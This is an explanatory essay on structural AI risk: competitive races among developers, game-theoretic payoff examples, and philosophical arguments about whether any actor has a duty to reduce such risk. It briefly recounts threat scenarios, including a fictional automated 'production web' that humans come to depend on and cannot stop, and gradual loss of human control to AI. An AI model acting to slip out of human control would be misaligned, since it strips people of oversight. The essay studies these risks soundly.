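# Whether structural AI risk leaves any actor with a duty to act

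## What structural risk is and what it takes to have a duty

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises from the incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from one faulty system or one wrongdoer. The standard example is a race among frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Each company would like to test its models for longer but expects a rival to release first if it does, so it tests somewhat less than it thinks wise. Governments that look to AI for military or economic strength face the same pressure. In this example, the chance of a disaster rises even though nobody wants harm and every model may work as its makers intended.

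*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the pressure spreads when one company cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner and the others have to match the cut or lose ground. The pressure grows when whoever is first takes most of the reward. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts in several rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing those of others. It treats "competitive dynamics" among developers and states as a risk in its own right. One expert expected firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable, but another thought there were "very easy things" that industry could do to make the race less intense.

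When a malicious user or a careless engineer causes harm, it is fairly clear who ought to behave differently. It is less clear in a race, where every competitor can blame the others. Whether any competitor, or anyone else, still has a duty to act depends on what "structural" means and on what must be true of an actor before it can have a duty. A duty to act here means a forward-looking obligation to take steps that reduce the risk.

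### Misuse, accidents and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe popularized the term "structural risk" in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically (such as making a deepfake for political disruption), and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend (such as a self-driving car misreading the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. Remedies then tend to target that step too, through guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain of causes is often much longer, which gives people more places to intervene.

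Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first illustration is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of how the First World War began, Europe's rail schedules interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments acting mostly in self-defence, and unsure of one another's plans, had little room to wait. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example only has to show that a technology can do damage without malfunctioning or being misused.

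Social scientists would describe the contrast as one between agency and structure. Someone who thinks about agency looks for the individual whose different behaviour would have reduced the danger, such as a malicious user who could have been given less access or an engineer who could have been more patient. Someone who thinks about structure asks why the dangerous choice was attractive to anyone in that position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

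AI and structure influence each other. AI can change the situation that states and firms are in. Better data collection might let one nuclear power track another's submarines and mobile missiles, and the exposed state, fearing that it could no longer retaliate, would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Existing incentives also shape how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They write that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the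 self-driving unit.

Both stories are called structural, but they differ in how much one person could have done. No single railway official could have kept the peace in 1914, whereas leaving one brake switched on at Uber would have saved a life, if the account is right. The Uber case is still structural because other engineers under the same pressure would probably have taken similar risks, at Uber or at a rival firm. One person can therefore be well placed to prevent a particular harm even when doing so would barely change the general risk of such harms.

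### Two definitions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe base the structural perspective on the assumption that, in many situations, the level of that general risk "would basically be left unchanged" if one agent changed its behaviour.

Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, uses a different test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, with Dafoe among the many co-authors) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper defines structural risks as harms that come from interactions between many parties, human or AI, and that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour". Aligning any single AI system better, or controlling it more tightly, would not have been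 enough either. Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does not knowingly cause harm against its developer's intent.

The two definitions sound similar but can classify the same case differently. Suppose that five developers, each run by one person, are racing, and that the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent but would fall to 8 per cent if one developer held back. If a disaster happens with all five racing, that developer's restraint probably would not have prevented it. Assuming that restraint never causes a disaster of its own, the disaster would have happened anyway in 0.08/0.10 = 80 per cent of such cases. The case therefore fits DeepMind's definition, at least if "would not have been prevented" means "would very likely have happened anyway". It does not fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption, because the developer could have removed a fifth of the risk, and a risk reduced by that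 much is not basically unchanged.

If one actor's restraint does not change the level of risk, that restraint would almost never have been enough to prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's condition therefore almost always implies DeepMind's. DeepMind's condition is weaker because it can hold when theirs does not. It covers more situations, but knowing that it holds gives less information about what a lone actor could achieve in any of them.

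The wording is also weaker in that Shah and colleagues refer to changing one *person's* behaviour, and a company is many people. A harm still meets their test for structural risk if the company as a whole could have prevented it but no single employee could have.

Whether an actor has a duty depends heavily on this. An actor who cannot prevent a harm may still be able to make it less likely, as a driver does by slowing down in fog, and that is ordinarily reason enough to act. But if Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption holds, a lone competitor who holds back does almost no good for anyone. They offer the assumption as a starting point for "many situations", with examples but no measurements, so it is not a finding about frontier AI. Calling the AI race structural does not settle whether the assumption holds for it.

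In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment and explicitly leave structural risks out of scope. They explain that structural risks are a much bigger category and that each may need its own approach. They also consider an AI developer badly placed to deal with these risks, which often call for new norms or institutions, and what counts as a solution may be a matter for wider political debate. Their examples range from AI companions that crowd out human relationships to a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities. They think technical work helps indirectly, because if engineers can align a model to any target they choose, regulators can require targets that are hard to write down precisely. Elsewhere in the plan, they call for broader consensus on safety standards to prevent a "race to the bottom" under competitive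 pressure.

These reasons explain why structural risks do not belong in a technical research plan. Shah and colleagues do not deny that developers have a duty to address these risks, and their reasons would not support denying it. Even if a problem is hard for a company to solve, or needs institutions that do not exist yet, the company may still have a duty to help build those institutions.

### Most real cases are mixed

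*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Whittlestone and a co-author, argues that structural risk is better understood as a perspective one can take on any risk than as a kind of risk alongside misuse and accidents. Taking this perspective means examining the incentives that lead even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

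Their examples support this. The Uber crash involved bad incentives, but also some incompetence by the engineers. Researchers who publish language models for the sake of reputation also respond to incentives, and if somebody then uses those models to mass-produce misinformation, malice is involved too. Only some of their cases involve neither incompetence nor malice, such as one in which capable actors hand more and more control to AI systems because they see no other way to stay economically and militarily competitive. Kilian (2024) takes a similar view in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, arguing that accidents and misuse are themselves products of a larger social and technical system, so studying them without that system will miss some of their causes.

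Whittlestone's co-author later went further, writing in a reply under the post that the terminology now seemed mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. A risk could be called structural when it is "mostly" a matter of incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. The same thread includes a suggestion to borrow the law's finer grades of conduct: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of harm (recklessness), a chance of harm that one should have known about (negligence), and true accident. Much of what is called structural risk falls in the middle of that scale.

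A pressure can be structural for one actor but not for another, so it is worth asking for whom it is structural. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) locates the problem inside the companies, arguing that they may drift towards failure through organisational dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while they complete all their safety procedures. For an engineer, the company is the structure, but its board can quickly change the engineer's incentives and faces structural pressure from the market instead.

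### Blame, duty and ability

Calling a risk "structural" makes it sound as though nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind plan, wrote in a comment on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that the word suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. There is a hint of this in the plan's overview of risk areas, which describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". Krueger thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural, but that developers are still negligent.

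But fault concerns who caused a harm and in what state of mind, while duty concerns who should now do what. The two often coincide, but someone can have a duty without being at fault. A doctor on a flight who did not cause another passenger's heart attack still ought to help. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example closer to AI. It describes a hypothetical platform that forecasts crop yields and predicts a 20 per cent fall in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. Prices jump, growers hoard, and people far away go hungry, though the forecast was accurate and its makers meant well. The paper argues that no individual can be held accountable for systemic harms like these, but it still assigns responsibilities. The platform should take care over who receives its forecasts and coordinate with the bodies that monitor food prices,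 companies should carry out thorough risk assessments, and democratic governments are presumably best placed to lead on enforcement. These positions are consistent, because someone may still have a duty to deal with a risk that is nobody's fault.

Moral duty is also distinct from legal duty. A legal duty exists because some authority has imposed it, and for many structural risks no authority has. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues point to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The firm broke the law in how it shared and used personal data, but regulators largely left alone the use of AI to aim political messages at individual voters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can place the same legal obligations on every competitor at once, but no overarching authority can do this between countries. The absence of a law does not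 show that a company or a state is morally free to carry on, and sometimes the moral duty is to get a law made.

A duty may belong to one actor or to several together. Suppose a cyclist is trapped under a car that two passers-by could lift together but neither could lift alone. It would be odd to excuse them both because neither could lift it alone. Philosophers would say that they have a joint duty, which neither can fulfil alone. If one of them has not noticed the cyclist, the other should at least call out. This is a duty to organise, which means taking steps towards forming a group that can act, and each actor has it separately. Rival companies are a harder case because they are competing with each other and may have no settled way of making decisions together.

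The cyclist example relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which says that an actor can have a duty only to do what it is able to do. Most philosophers accept some version of this ability condition. It rules out fewer duties than it seems to, because the result depends on how the act is described. A frontier developer cannot end the AI race, but it can delay a release, publish its safety test results, or tell a legislature that it would welcome a rule that bound everybody. Whether it can *reduce the risk* by taking any of these steps depends on how its rivals respond. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption bears only on this question, since they suggest that a change in one actor's behaviour may make little difference, not that the actor is unable to change. Anyone who argues from the ability condition that no competitor has a duty to act must therefore apply it to reducing the risk,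 not to the steps themselves.

Being unable to do something also differs from being able to do it only at great sacrifice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and left it at an operational disadvantage. A state in that position can refuse, though it would lose military strength, perhaps a great deal. The sacrifice involved can weaken or even defeat a duty, and moral theories differ on how much sacrifice a duty can require. But anyone who cites the sacrifice as a reason not to act has to weigh it against the harm at stake, which someone truly unable to act does not. Sacrifice can also lead to inability over time. A company that holds back for long enough may lose its investors and best staff, and with them the power to influence anything at the frontier, but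 it is still able to hold back when it makes the decision. The Uber engineers could have left the brake on. They might have lost their unit for it, but that loss is small compared with a pedestrian's death.

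## The case that nobody has a duty to act

The worry that structural risk leaves nobody with a duty to act rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An actor has a duty to reduce a risk only if it can reduce it.
2. No single competitor can reduce a structural risk.
3. The competitors together could reduce it, but they are not an agent, and only agents have duties.
4. No other actor has both the power to reduce it and the mandate to do so.

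If all four premises are true, nobody has a duty to reduce the risk, however large it is. A mandate here means recognised authority to act on behalf of the people affected. The argument has to mention it because some actors have power without a mandate. An air force might well slow the race by bombing a foreign developer's data centres, but few people would conclude that its government is obliged to do so. "Can" therefore has to mean "can by permissible means", as it often does in ordinary life. Someone who could keep a promise only by stealing a car does not have to keep it.

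Each premise has a serious defence, but few writers accept the whole argument. Those who defend one premise usually reject another. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated both AI developers and governance bodies as highly responsible for dealing with most of the risks they considered.

The first premise is the ability condition. The usual reason for accepting it is that a duty should guide what people do, and no instruction can guide anyone to do the impossible. It also seems unfair to criticise people for failing to do what they could never have done. The other premises are more controversial.

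### One driver and one developer

The best-known defence of the claim that a lone actor can do nothing comes from climate ethics. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive purely for fun. He considers many moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none of them gives individuals an obligation to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The most obvious candidate is the principle that people should not harm others. He replies that one drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will happen whether or not he goes and would not happen unless a great many other people also burned fuel. He compares the drive to pouring a little water into a river already in flood, which adds to the flood but leaves the people downstream no worse off.

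Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an unnecessary act can sometimes cause harm. If five people are pushing a car over a cliff with a passenger locked inside and a sixth joins in, the sixth does wrong even though the car would have gone over anyway. He says this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while a Sunday driver does neither. A frontier developer does not intend a disaster either. Its conduct is normal compared with that of its rivals, who are also racing, but unusual compared with that of most other companies. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, object that "everybody does it" is a weak excuse in any case, because supporters of slavery in the American South could have used it too.

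Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) argue in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* that what matters morally about an act is "the difference that marginal additions will make". On this principle, what counts is how much the total risk would change if a developer held back, not the developer's share of it. If the risk would not change at all, the principle gives the developer no reason to hold back. Budolfson defends a similar idea, that people do not have to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, illustrates it with a town that will flood unless enough residents help to build a levee. Someone who knows that far too few are helping does not seem obliged to join in.

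These principles fit a frontier developer less well than they fit a driver. A driver is one of an enormous number of people, and the claim that one driver can do nothing depends only on how small one car's emissions are. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong also defend only "reasonable amounts" of emissions. There are few frontier developers, and each is large. If restraint by one of them is futile, that is probably because its rivals cancel it out. Customers, investors and researchers might move to whichever company keeps going, so the race would continue at the same speed with one fewer competitor. The claim that a lone developer can do nothing therefore depends on a prediction about how its rivals will respond.

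Skjerve and Lavik also distinguish several situations that discussions of futility tend to treat as one. In a "drop-in-the-ocean" case, each act has a tiny but real effect. They think even a tiny harm needs some justification, just as it would be wrong to pinch somebody's finger for no reason. In an "overkill" case, the harm is inevitable whatever the person does. Their example is a man on a plane who keeps eating peanuts while a doctor struggles to save a passenger with a severe nut allergy. He does so because he has every reason to believe the harm has already been done. They expect most people to find his behaviour wrong, though they leave open whether he violates a duty. In a "threshold" case, harm occurs only once enough people act the same way, and no one person knows it is inevitable. Parents who refuse a measles vaccine for their child will probably not affect anyone else's health,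 but their refusal could be the one that ends their community's herd immunity.

Futility is a better excuse in an overkill case than in the others. Skjerve and Lavik deny that climate change is such a case, because nobody can be sure that it is too late to act or that politics will never change. A developer likewise rarely knows that its rivals will race whatever it does, and Budolfson's principle would not excuse a developer that merely suspects this.

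### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive pressure mathematically. In the model, *n* teams each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect whether the winner's AI is safe.

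Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its precautions by a small amount *ε*:

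- The cut raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* to the team, so the cut gains it about *εse*/*μ*.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. In those cases, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, so it costs the team about *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* is smaller than *en*, and zero otherwise.

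With *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams would each choose *s* = 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams would each choose *s* = 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity would remove the risk for two teams and lower it to 60 per cent for five. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because differences in capability then matter more than the small lead a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

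Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take bigger risks to catch up. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so the risk is higher when the race is close. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, the risk is 25 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 50 per cent when each team knows only its own, and about 52 per cent when all capabilities are public. At lower levels of enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but the risk is always lowest when teams have neither.

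In the model, one competitor can reduce the risk by slowing down, because a cautious team sometimes still wins. If one of the two teams that each chose *s* = 0.5 switches to complete safety and the other does not react, the cautious team wins one race in eight instead of one in two. Those races end safely, so the overall risk falls from 50 to about 44 per cent. The team's own expected payoff halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. The model may seem to support the claim that one competitor cannot reduce the risk, because a team that slows down and loses has no influence over the winner's AI.

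Among five teams, a lone team that switched from *s* = 0.2 to complete safety would win only about one race in 16,000, and the risk would barely fall from 80 per cent. A modest increase to about *s* = 0.37 would do more good, but would still lower the risk by only a little over one percentage point. The claim that a single competitor can do nothing is therefore nearly true in the model when there are several evenly matched rivals, but false when there are two. By definition, though, a team at the equilibrium cannot gain by being more careful on its own.

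All this depends on the strong simplifying assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that each unit of precaution reduces speed by exactly one unit. Armstrong and colleagues do not ask who has a duty to act, but they suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

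### A race between two labs

A simpler example clarifies what "cannot" means in a race. Two AI labs each decide whether to race or hold back. If both race, each earns 50 in the market. If both hold back, each earns 45. If only one races, it earns 90 and the other earns 10. A catastrophe would cost each lab 500. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both race, 8 per cent if only one races and 2 per cent if both hold back.

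Each lab's net payoff is its market earnings minus the expected cost of a catastrophe. If only one lab races, for example, its net payoff is 90 − (0.08 × 500) = 50. The last column shows how the payoffs change if a catastrophe would cost each lab 1,000.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Market earnings | Net payoff if a catastrophe costs 500 | Net payoff if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 50 each | 0 each | −50 each |
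| One races, one holds back | 8% | racer 90, holder 10 | racer 50, holder −30 | racer 10, holder −70 |
| Both hold back | 2% | 45 each | 35 each | 25 each |

If the cost is 500, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. When its rival races, a lab gets 0 by racing and −30 by holding back; when its rival holds back, it gets 50 by racing and 35 by holding back. Racing is better for a lab either way, so two self-interested labs will both race and get 0, although each would have got 35 if both had held back.

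At a cost of 1,000, the labs are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. If its rival holds back, a lab now gets 25 by holding back too and only 10 by racing. If its rival races, the lab still does better to race, getting −50 instead of −70. Trust would be enough to solve this problem, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a lab would do better to race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

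The change comes from how much a lab would lose in a catastrophe. When its rival is holding back, a lab that switches to racing earns 45 more in the market but raises the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points. That increase adds 30 to the lab's expected losses if it would lose 500 in a catastrophe, and 60 if it would lose 1,000. Racing against a rival that holds back therefore benefits the lab only if it would lose less than 750. If it would lose more than 2,000, the lab would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

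In both games, a lab that holds back alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent, but its own payoff falls by 30 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 20 in the assurance game. If a catastrophe would lower the rest of the world's payoff by 100,000, that cut of two percentage points is worth 2,000 to other people. Since the lab can reduce the risk, the ability condition does not excuse it. If anything does, it is the size of its sacrifice, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 30 against a gain of 2,000 for others.

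The risk in this example is additive, meaning that it falls each time one more competitor holds back, though not necessarily by the same amount. Here the first lab to hold back lowers it by two percentage points and the second by six.

Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent when only one lab holds back. This is weakest-link risk, where the least careful competitor sets the level of danger, as might happen if a single careless release were enough to cause the disaster. When only one lab races, the payoffs become 40 for the racer and −40 for the lab that holds back if the loss from a catastrophe is 500, and −10 and −90 if it is 1,000. The first case is still a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game. So nobody can tell from the type of game alone whether one lab's restraint would lower the risk.

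With weakest-link risk, a lab whose rival is racing cannot reduce the danger. Even if it gave up everything it earns, the chance of catastrophe would still be 10 per cent. Lone restraint would not be worthwhile for the lab or for anyone else, no matter how bad a catastrophe would be. The claim that no single competitor can reduce the risk is true only in this version of the example.

Even then, the lab's restraint is useless only if the rival races. If the rival holds back, the lab's own restraint lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, a larger effect than either lab has in the additive version. If the lab thinks there is a one in four chance that the rival will hold back, its restraint lowers the expected risk by a quarter of eight percentage points, or two points. That is as much as it would achieve against a racing rival if the risk were additive. The lab can therefore rule out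 making a difference only if it is certain that its rival will race.

### A group that cannot decide

In every version of the example, the two labs can cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent by acting together. Krueger made a similar point about the real world in the comments under his post, writing that people who coordinated effectively could forgo dangerous AI technologies more or less indefinitely. The objection is that the developers as a group may not be the sort of thing that can have a duty.

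On this view, only an agent can have duties, and an agent must be able to consider reasons, reach a decision and carry it out. A company can do this through its board and managers. Frontier developers as a group have no board, vote or budget. If somebody tells "the developers" to slow down, nobody can accept the instruction for all of them. The reason for the ability condition applies here too, since a duty that nobody can take up does not guide anyone.

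Sinnott-Armstrong argues that members of a group that causes harm do not automatically have a duty to stop taking part. He imagines an airport where everyone talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, and he denies that one traveller does wrong by talking as loudly as the rest when the others will carry on regardless. But his example again assumes that one person's silence would help nobody, so it gives no independent reason to think that a developer has no duty to act when its restraint would lower the risk a little.

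Schwenkenbecher (2014) observes that people conventionally assign duties over climate change, for good reasons, to institutional agents, usually states and sometimes federations such as the European Union. This convention fits the view that only agents can have duties, but does not prove it, because there may be practical reasons to turn to states first. The philosopher Virginia Held has argued that even an unorganised group can sometimes be morally responsible for failing to act.

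*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI harms to whole societies by whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. It classes a harm as "diffusion of responsibility" if no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. The other categories all involve identifiable creators, and range from technologies whose impact is unexpectedly large to deliberate use as a weapon.

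Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from different companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. In their main fictional example, companies use software to automate first their management and then almost everything else. Companies that keep human workers fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without any human involvement. By the time people agree that it is harming them, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. Critch and Russell warn that such interactions could take the world down a path that "no individual company might be responsible for preventing", or even able to notice.

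The category gives less support to the idea that nobody has a duty than it may seem to. It covers cases where nobody is *uniquely* accountable, but many actors could still each be partly accountable. It also leaves out many of the disasters that a race could cause. If a developer cuts its safety tests under pressure and its model then causes a catastrophe, the pressure helps to explain the cuts, but the developer is still identifiable as the model's creator. The case might then count as "willful indifference", Critch and Russell's category for creators who knowingly allow harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.

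### Power and mandate

The remaining candidates are governments and international bodies. The best argument that none of them is suitable is that they tend not to have both the power and the mandate to act. The race crosses borders and, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted, no authority stands above states. A powerful state may be able to pressure foreign companies, but the people affected have not authorised it to act for them.

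Critch and Russell come closest to describing this gap for AI. They wrote in 2023 that the United States had no algorithm regulator as influential as the Food and Drug Administration. The European Union could enforce its data protection law, but unless other places adopted similar rules, such laws might determine only where harmful algorithms ran. In one of their stories, employers and police use a tool that predicts who will be arrested, and innocent people who cannot find work end up stealing to survive. Courts and regulators struggle to ban the tool because it relies on publicly available information. Critch and Russell think one or more institutions will eventually have to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide, and they mention government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation and a professional standards body as candidates.

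They describe the gap to argue that somebody should fill it. They point out that small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody could detect the lead in a single meal. Individual consumers could not have solved this problem, but regulation did. A missing regulator is therefore weak evidence that governments *cannot* act. If a legislature could create a regulator and has chosen not to, it can still reduce the risk in its own country.

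Sinnott-Armstrong would also reject the claim that nobody else can act. If a bridge is unsafe, he argues, the government ought to repair it. A resident does not have to fill one of the cracks, but should press the government to do its job. He likewise thinks that individuals may enjoy their Sunday drives despite climate change, but ought to work for laws that would prohibit them. Budolfson agrees that individuals should support effective climate policy even if they do not have to reduce their own emissions. Both can therefore accept that one driver's restraint makes no difference without concluding that nobody has a duty to act.

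Freiman argues that if futility excuses people from cutting their emissions, it should also excuse them from political action. The chance that one vote decides a US presidential election is about one in 60 million, and a climate protest would have been just as effective with one fewer person. Voting takes little time, but working out which candidate has the better climate policy takes a lot of effort. Freiman does not say whether futility is an excuse, only that it must apply to both or to neither.

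If he is right and futility excuses people, almost no private citizen has a duty to cut emissions or to press the government to act. For individuals, this comes close to the conclusion that nobody has a duty to act. The argument is less persuasive for a frontier developer, which has far more influence over AI policy than one voter has over an election. A developer can also lose much less by lobbying for a rule that binds everyone than by holding back alone. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two labs, a rule that made both hold back would raise each lab's payoff from 0 to 35, so a lab that successfully campaigned for the rule would gain overall if campaigning reduced its payoff by less than 35.

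## The case that every competitor has a duty of its own

The second premise is that no single competitor can reduce a structural risk. Some philosophers reply that a competitor nearly always has some chance of reducing it, and that this is enough to give it a duty. Others think the premise matters less than it seems, because people can have duties concerning a harm they could not have prevented alone. If either reply is correct, a frontier developer can have a duty before any rival agrees to act.

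### A small chance of a large difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers a shopper who buys a chicken. He assumes that the chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A shopper who does not know the day's sales therefore has a 1/25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, and the expected harm is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken's suffering. The result is the same for a crate of any size *T*, since (1/*T*) × *T* = 1.

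Kagan points out that whether a shopper's purchase makes a difference depends on whether the day's total is a multiple of 25, not on whether the shopper completes a batch. If the shop sells 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates. He would have ordered two even if the fiftieth shopper had walked past, because the next shopper would have become the fiftieth. If the shop sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 shoppers could have prevented the second order by not buying. For someone with no information about the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is again 1/25.

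The same reasoning applies to AI if the risk falls only once enough developers hold back. Suppose five developers are racing, and the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent but would fall to 2 per cent if at least three held back. One developer thinks each of the other four has an even chance of holding back, independently of the rest. Its choice is decisive if exactly two of the four hold back, which has a probability of 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. By holding back, it lowers the expected risk by 0.375 × 8 = 3 percentage points. If it thinks each rival has only a one in ten chance of holding back, the reduction is about 0.4 points, which is still a lot when the harm is a catastrophe.

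Because there are so few developers, each has a real chance of making the difference, even if it knows little about its rivals. For comparison, suppose that a billion drivers are each deciding whether to cut back, and the benefit depends on a majority doing so. If each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of cutting back, one driver has about a one in 40,000 chance of being decisive. If each has a 49 per cent chance, the driver's chance of being decisive practically vanishes, because the others will almost certainly fall short of a majority by millions. With five developers, one developer's chance of being decisive is about 37.5 per cent in both cases.

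The calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently, but in practice they watch one another. If they would all race or all hold back together, the developer's choice is less likely to be decisive by itself, though it may have more influence on what the rivals choose.

Even remote chances can matter. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, discusses an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. To find the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate, he multiplies the average American's gain from that candidate's victory by the number of Americans, then divides by 100 million. With more than 200 million Americans, the result is more than twice the average gain, before he subtracts the costs of voting.

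Budolfson disputes such calculations in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. As Nefsky explains in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, he argues that if one car's emissions pushed the world past a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later. Nefsky thinks the best reply is that global emissions may one day peak exactly at a threshold, in which case each drive would have made the difference. But she considers such a peak extremely unlikely.

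Budolfson's objection is weaker in the case of a developer. If one company does not release a dangerous model, a rival may release a similar one, but perhaps months later. A delay of a few months gives governments and safety researchers time to act, unlike a delay of a fraction of a second.

Kagan allows one exception. If a shopper knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, buying the 67th would have no bad results, and Kagan would have no consequentialist objection to it. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, agrees that there is no point in trying to cooperate with people who are certain to do the harm regardless. It adds that "the fault here clearly lies with the bad actors", not with a moral theory that excuses the one person who gave up. This does little to excuse developers, because each is among the actors its competitors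 consider when deciding what to do.

### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that Kagan's approach covers every case. She argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) that some acts have no chance of making a difference and others have a negligible chance. She uses an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One more pint gives each man one more drop, which seems too little for him to feel, but if nobody pours, the men go on suffering.

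Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He imagines a victim wired to a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would have to say the same after one switch, after two, and so on up to a thousand, when he is plainly in agony. At least one switch must therefore make a difference he can feel, and each person at the machine has a chance of controlling it. Nefsky finds this kind of argument unconvincing. The dispute is partly about vague boundaries, such as which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap.

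Nefsky also thinks that judging acts by their expected harm gives the wrong answers about individual people. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Ms Green's drives could have the same emissions and expected benefit as one of Ms Lavish's. Anyone who judges each drive by its expected results must condemn both or neither, and Nefsky finds either verdict implausible.

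Her alternative is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023) sets out the conditions in *The problem of collective impact*. An act can help if, when the person acts, the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way, and might occur at least partly because enough people do. The pint of water meets both conditions as long as nobody knows whether the cart will be full. If a reliable machine will top up the cart whatever happens, the pint is superfluous.

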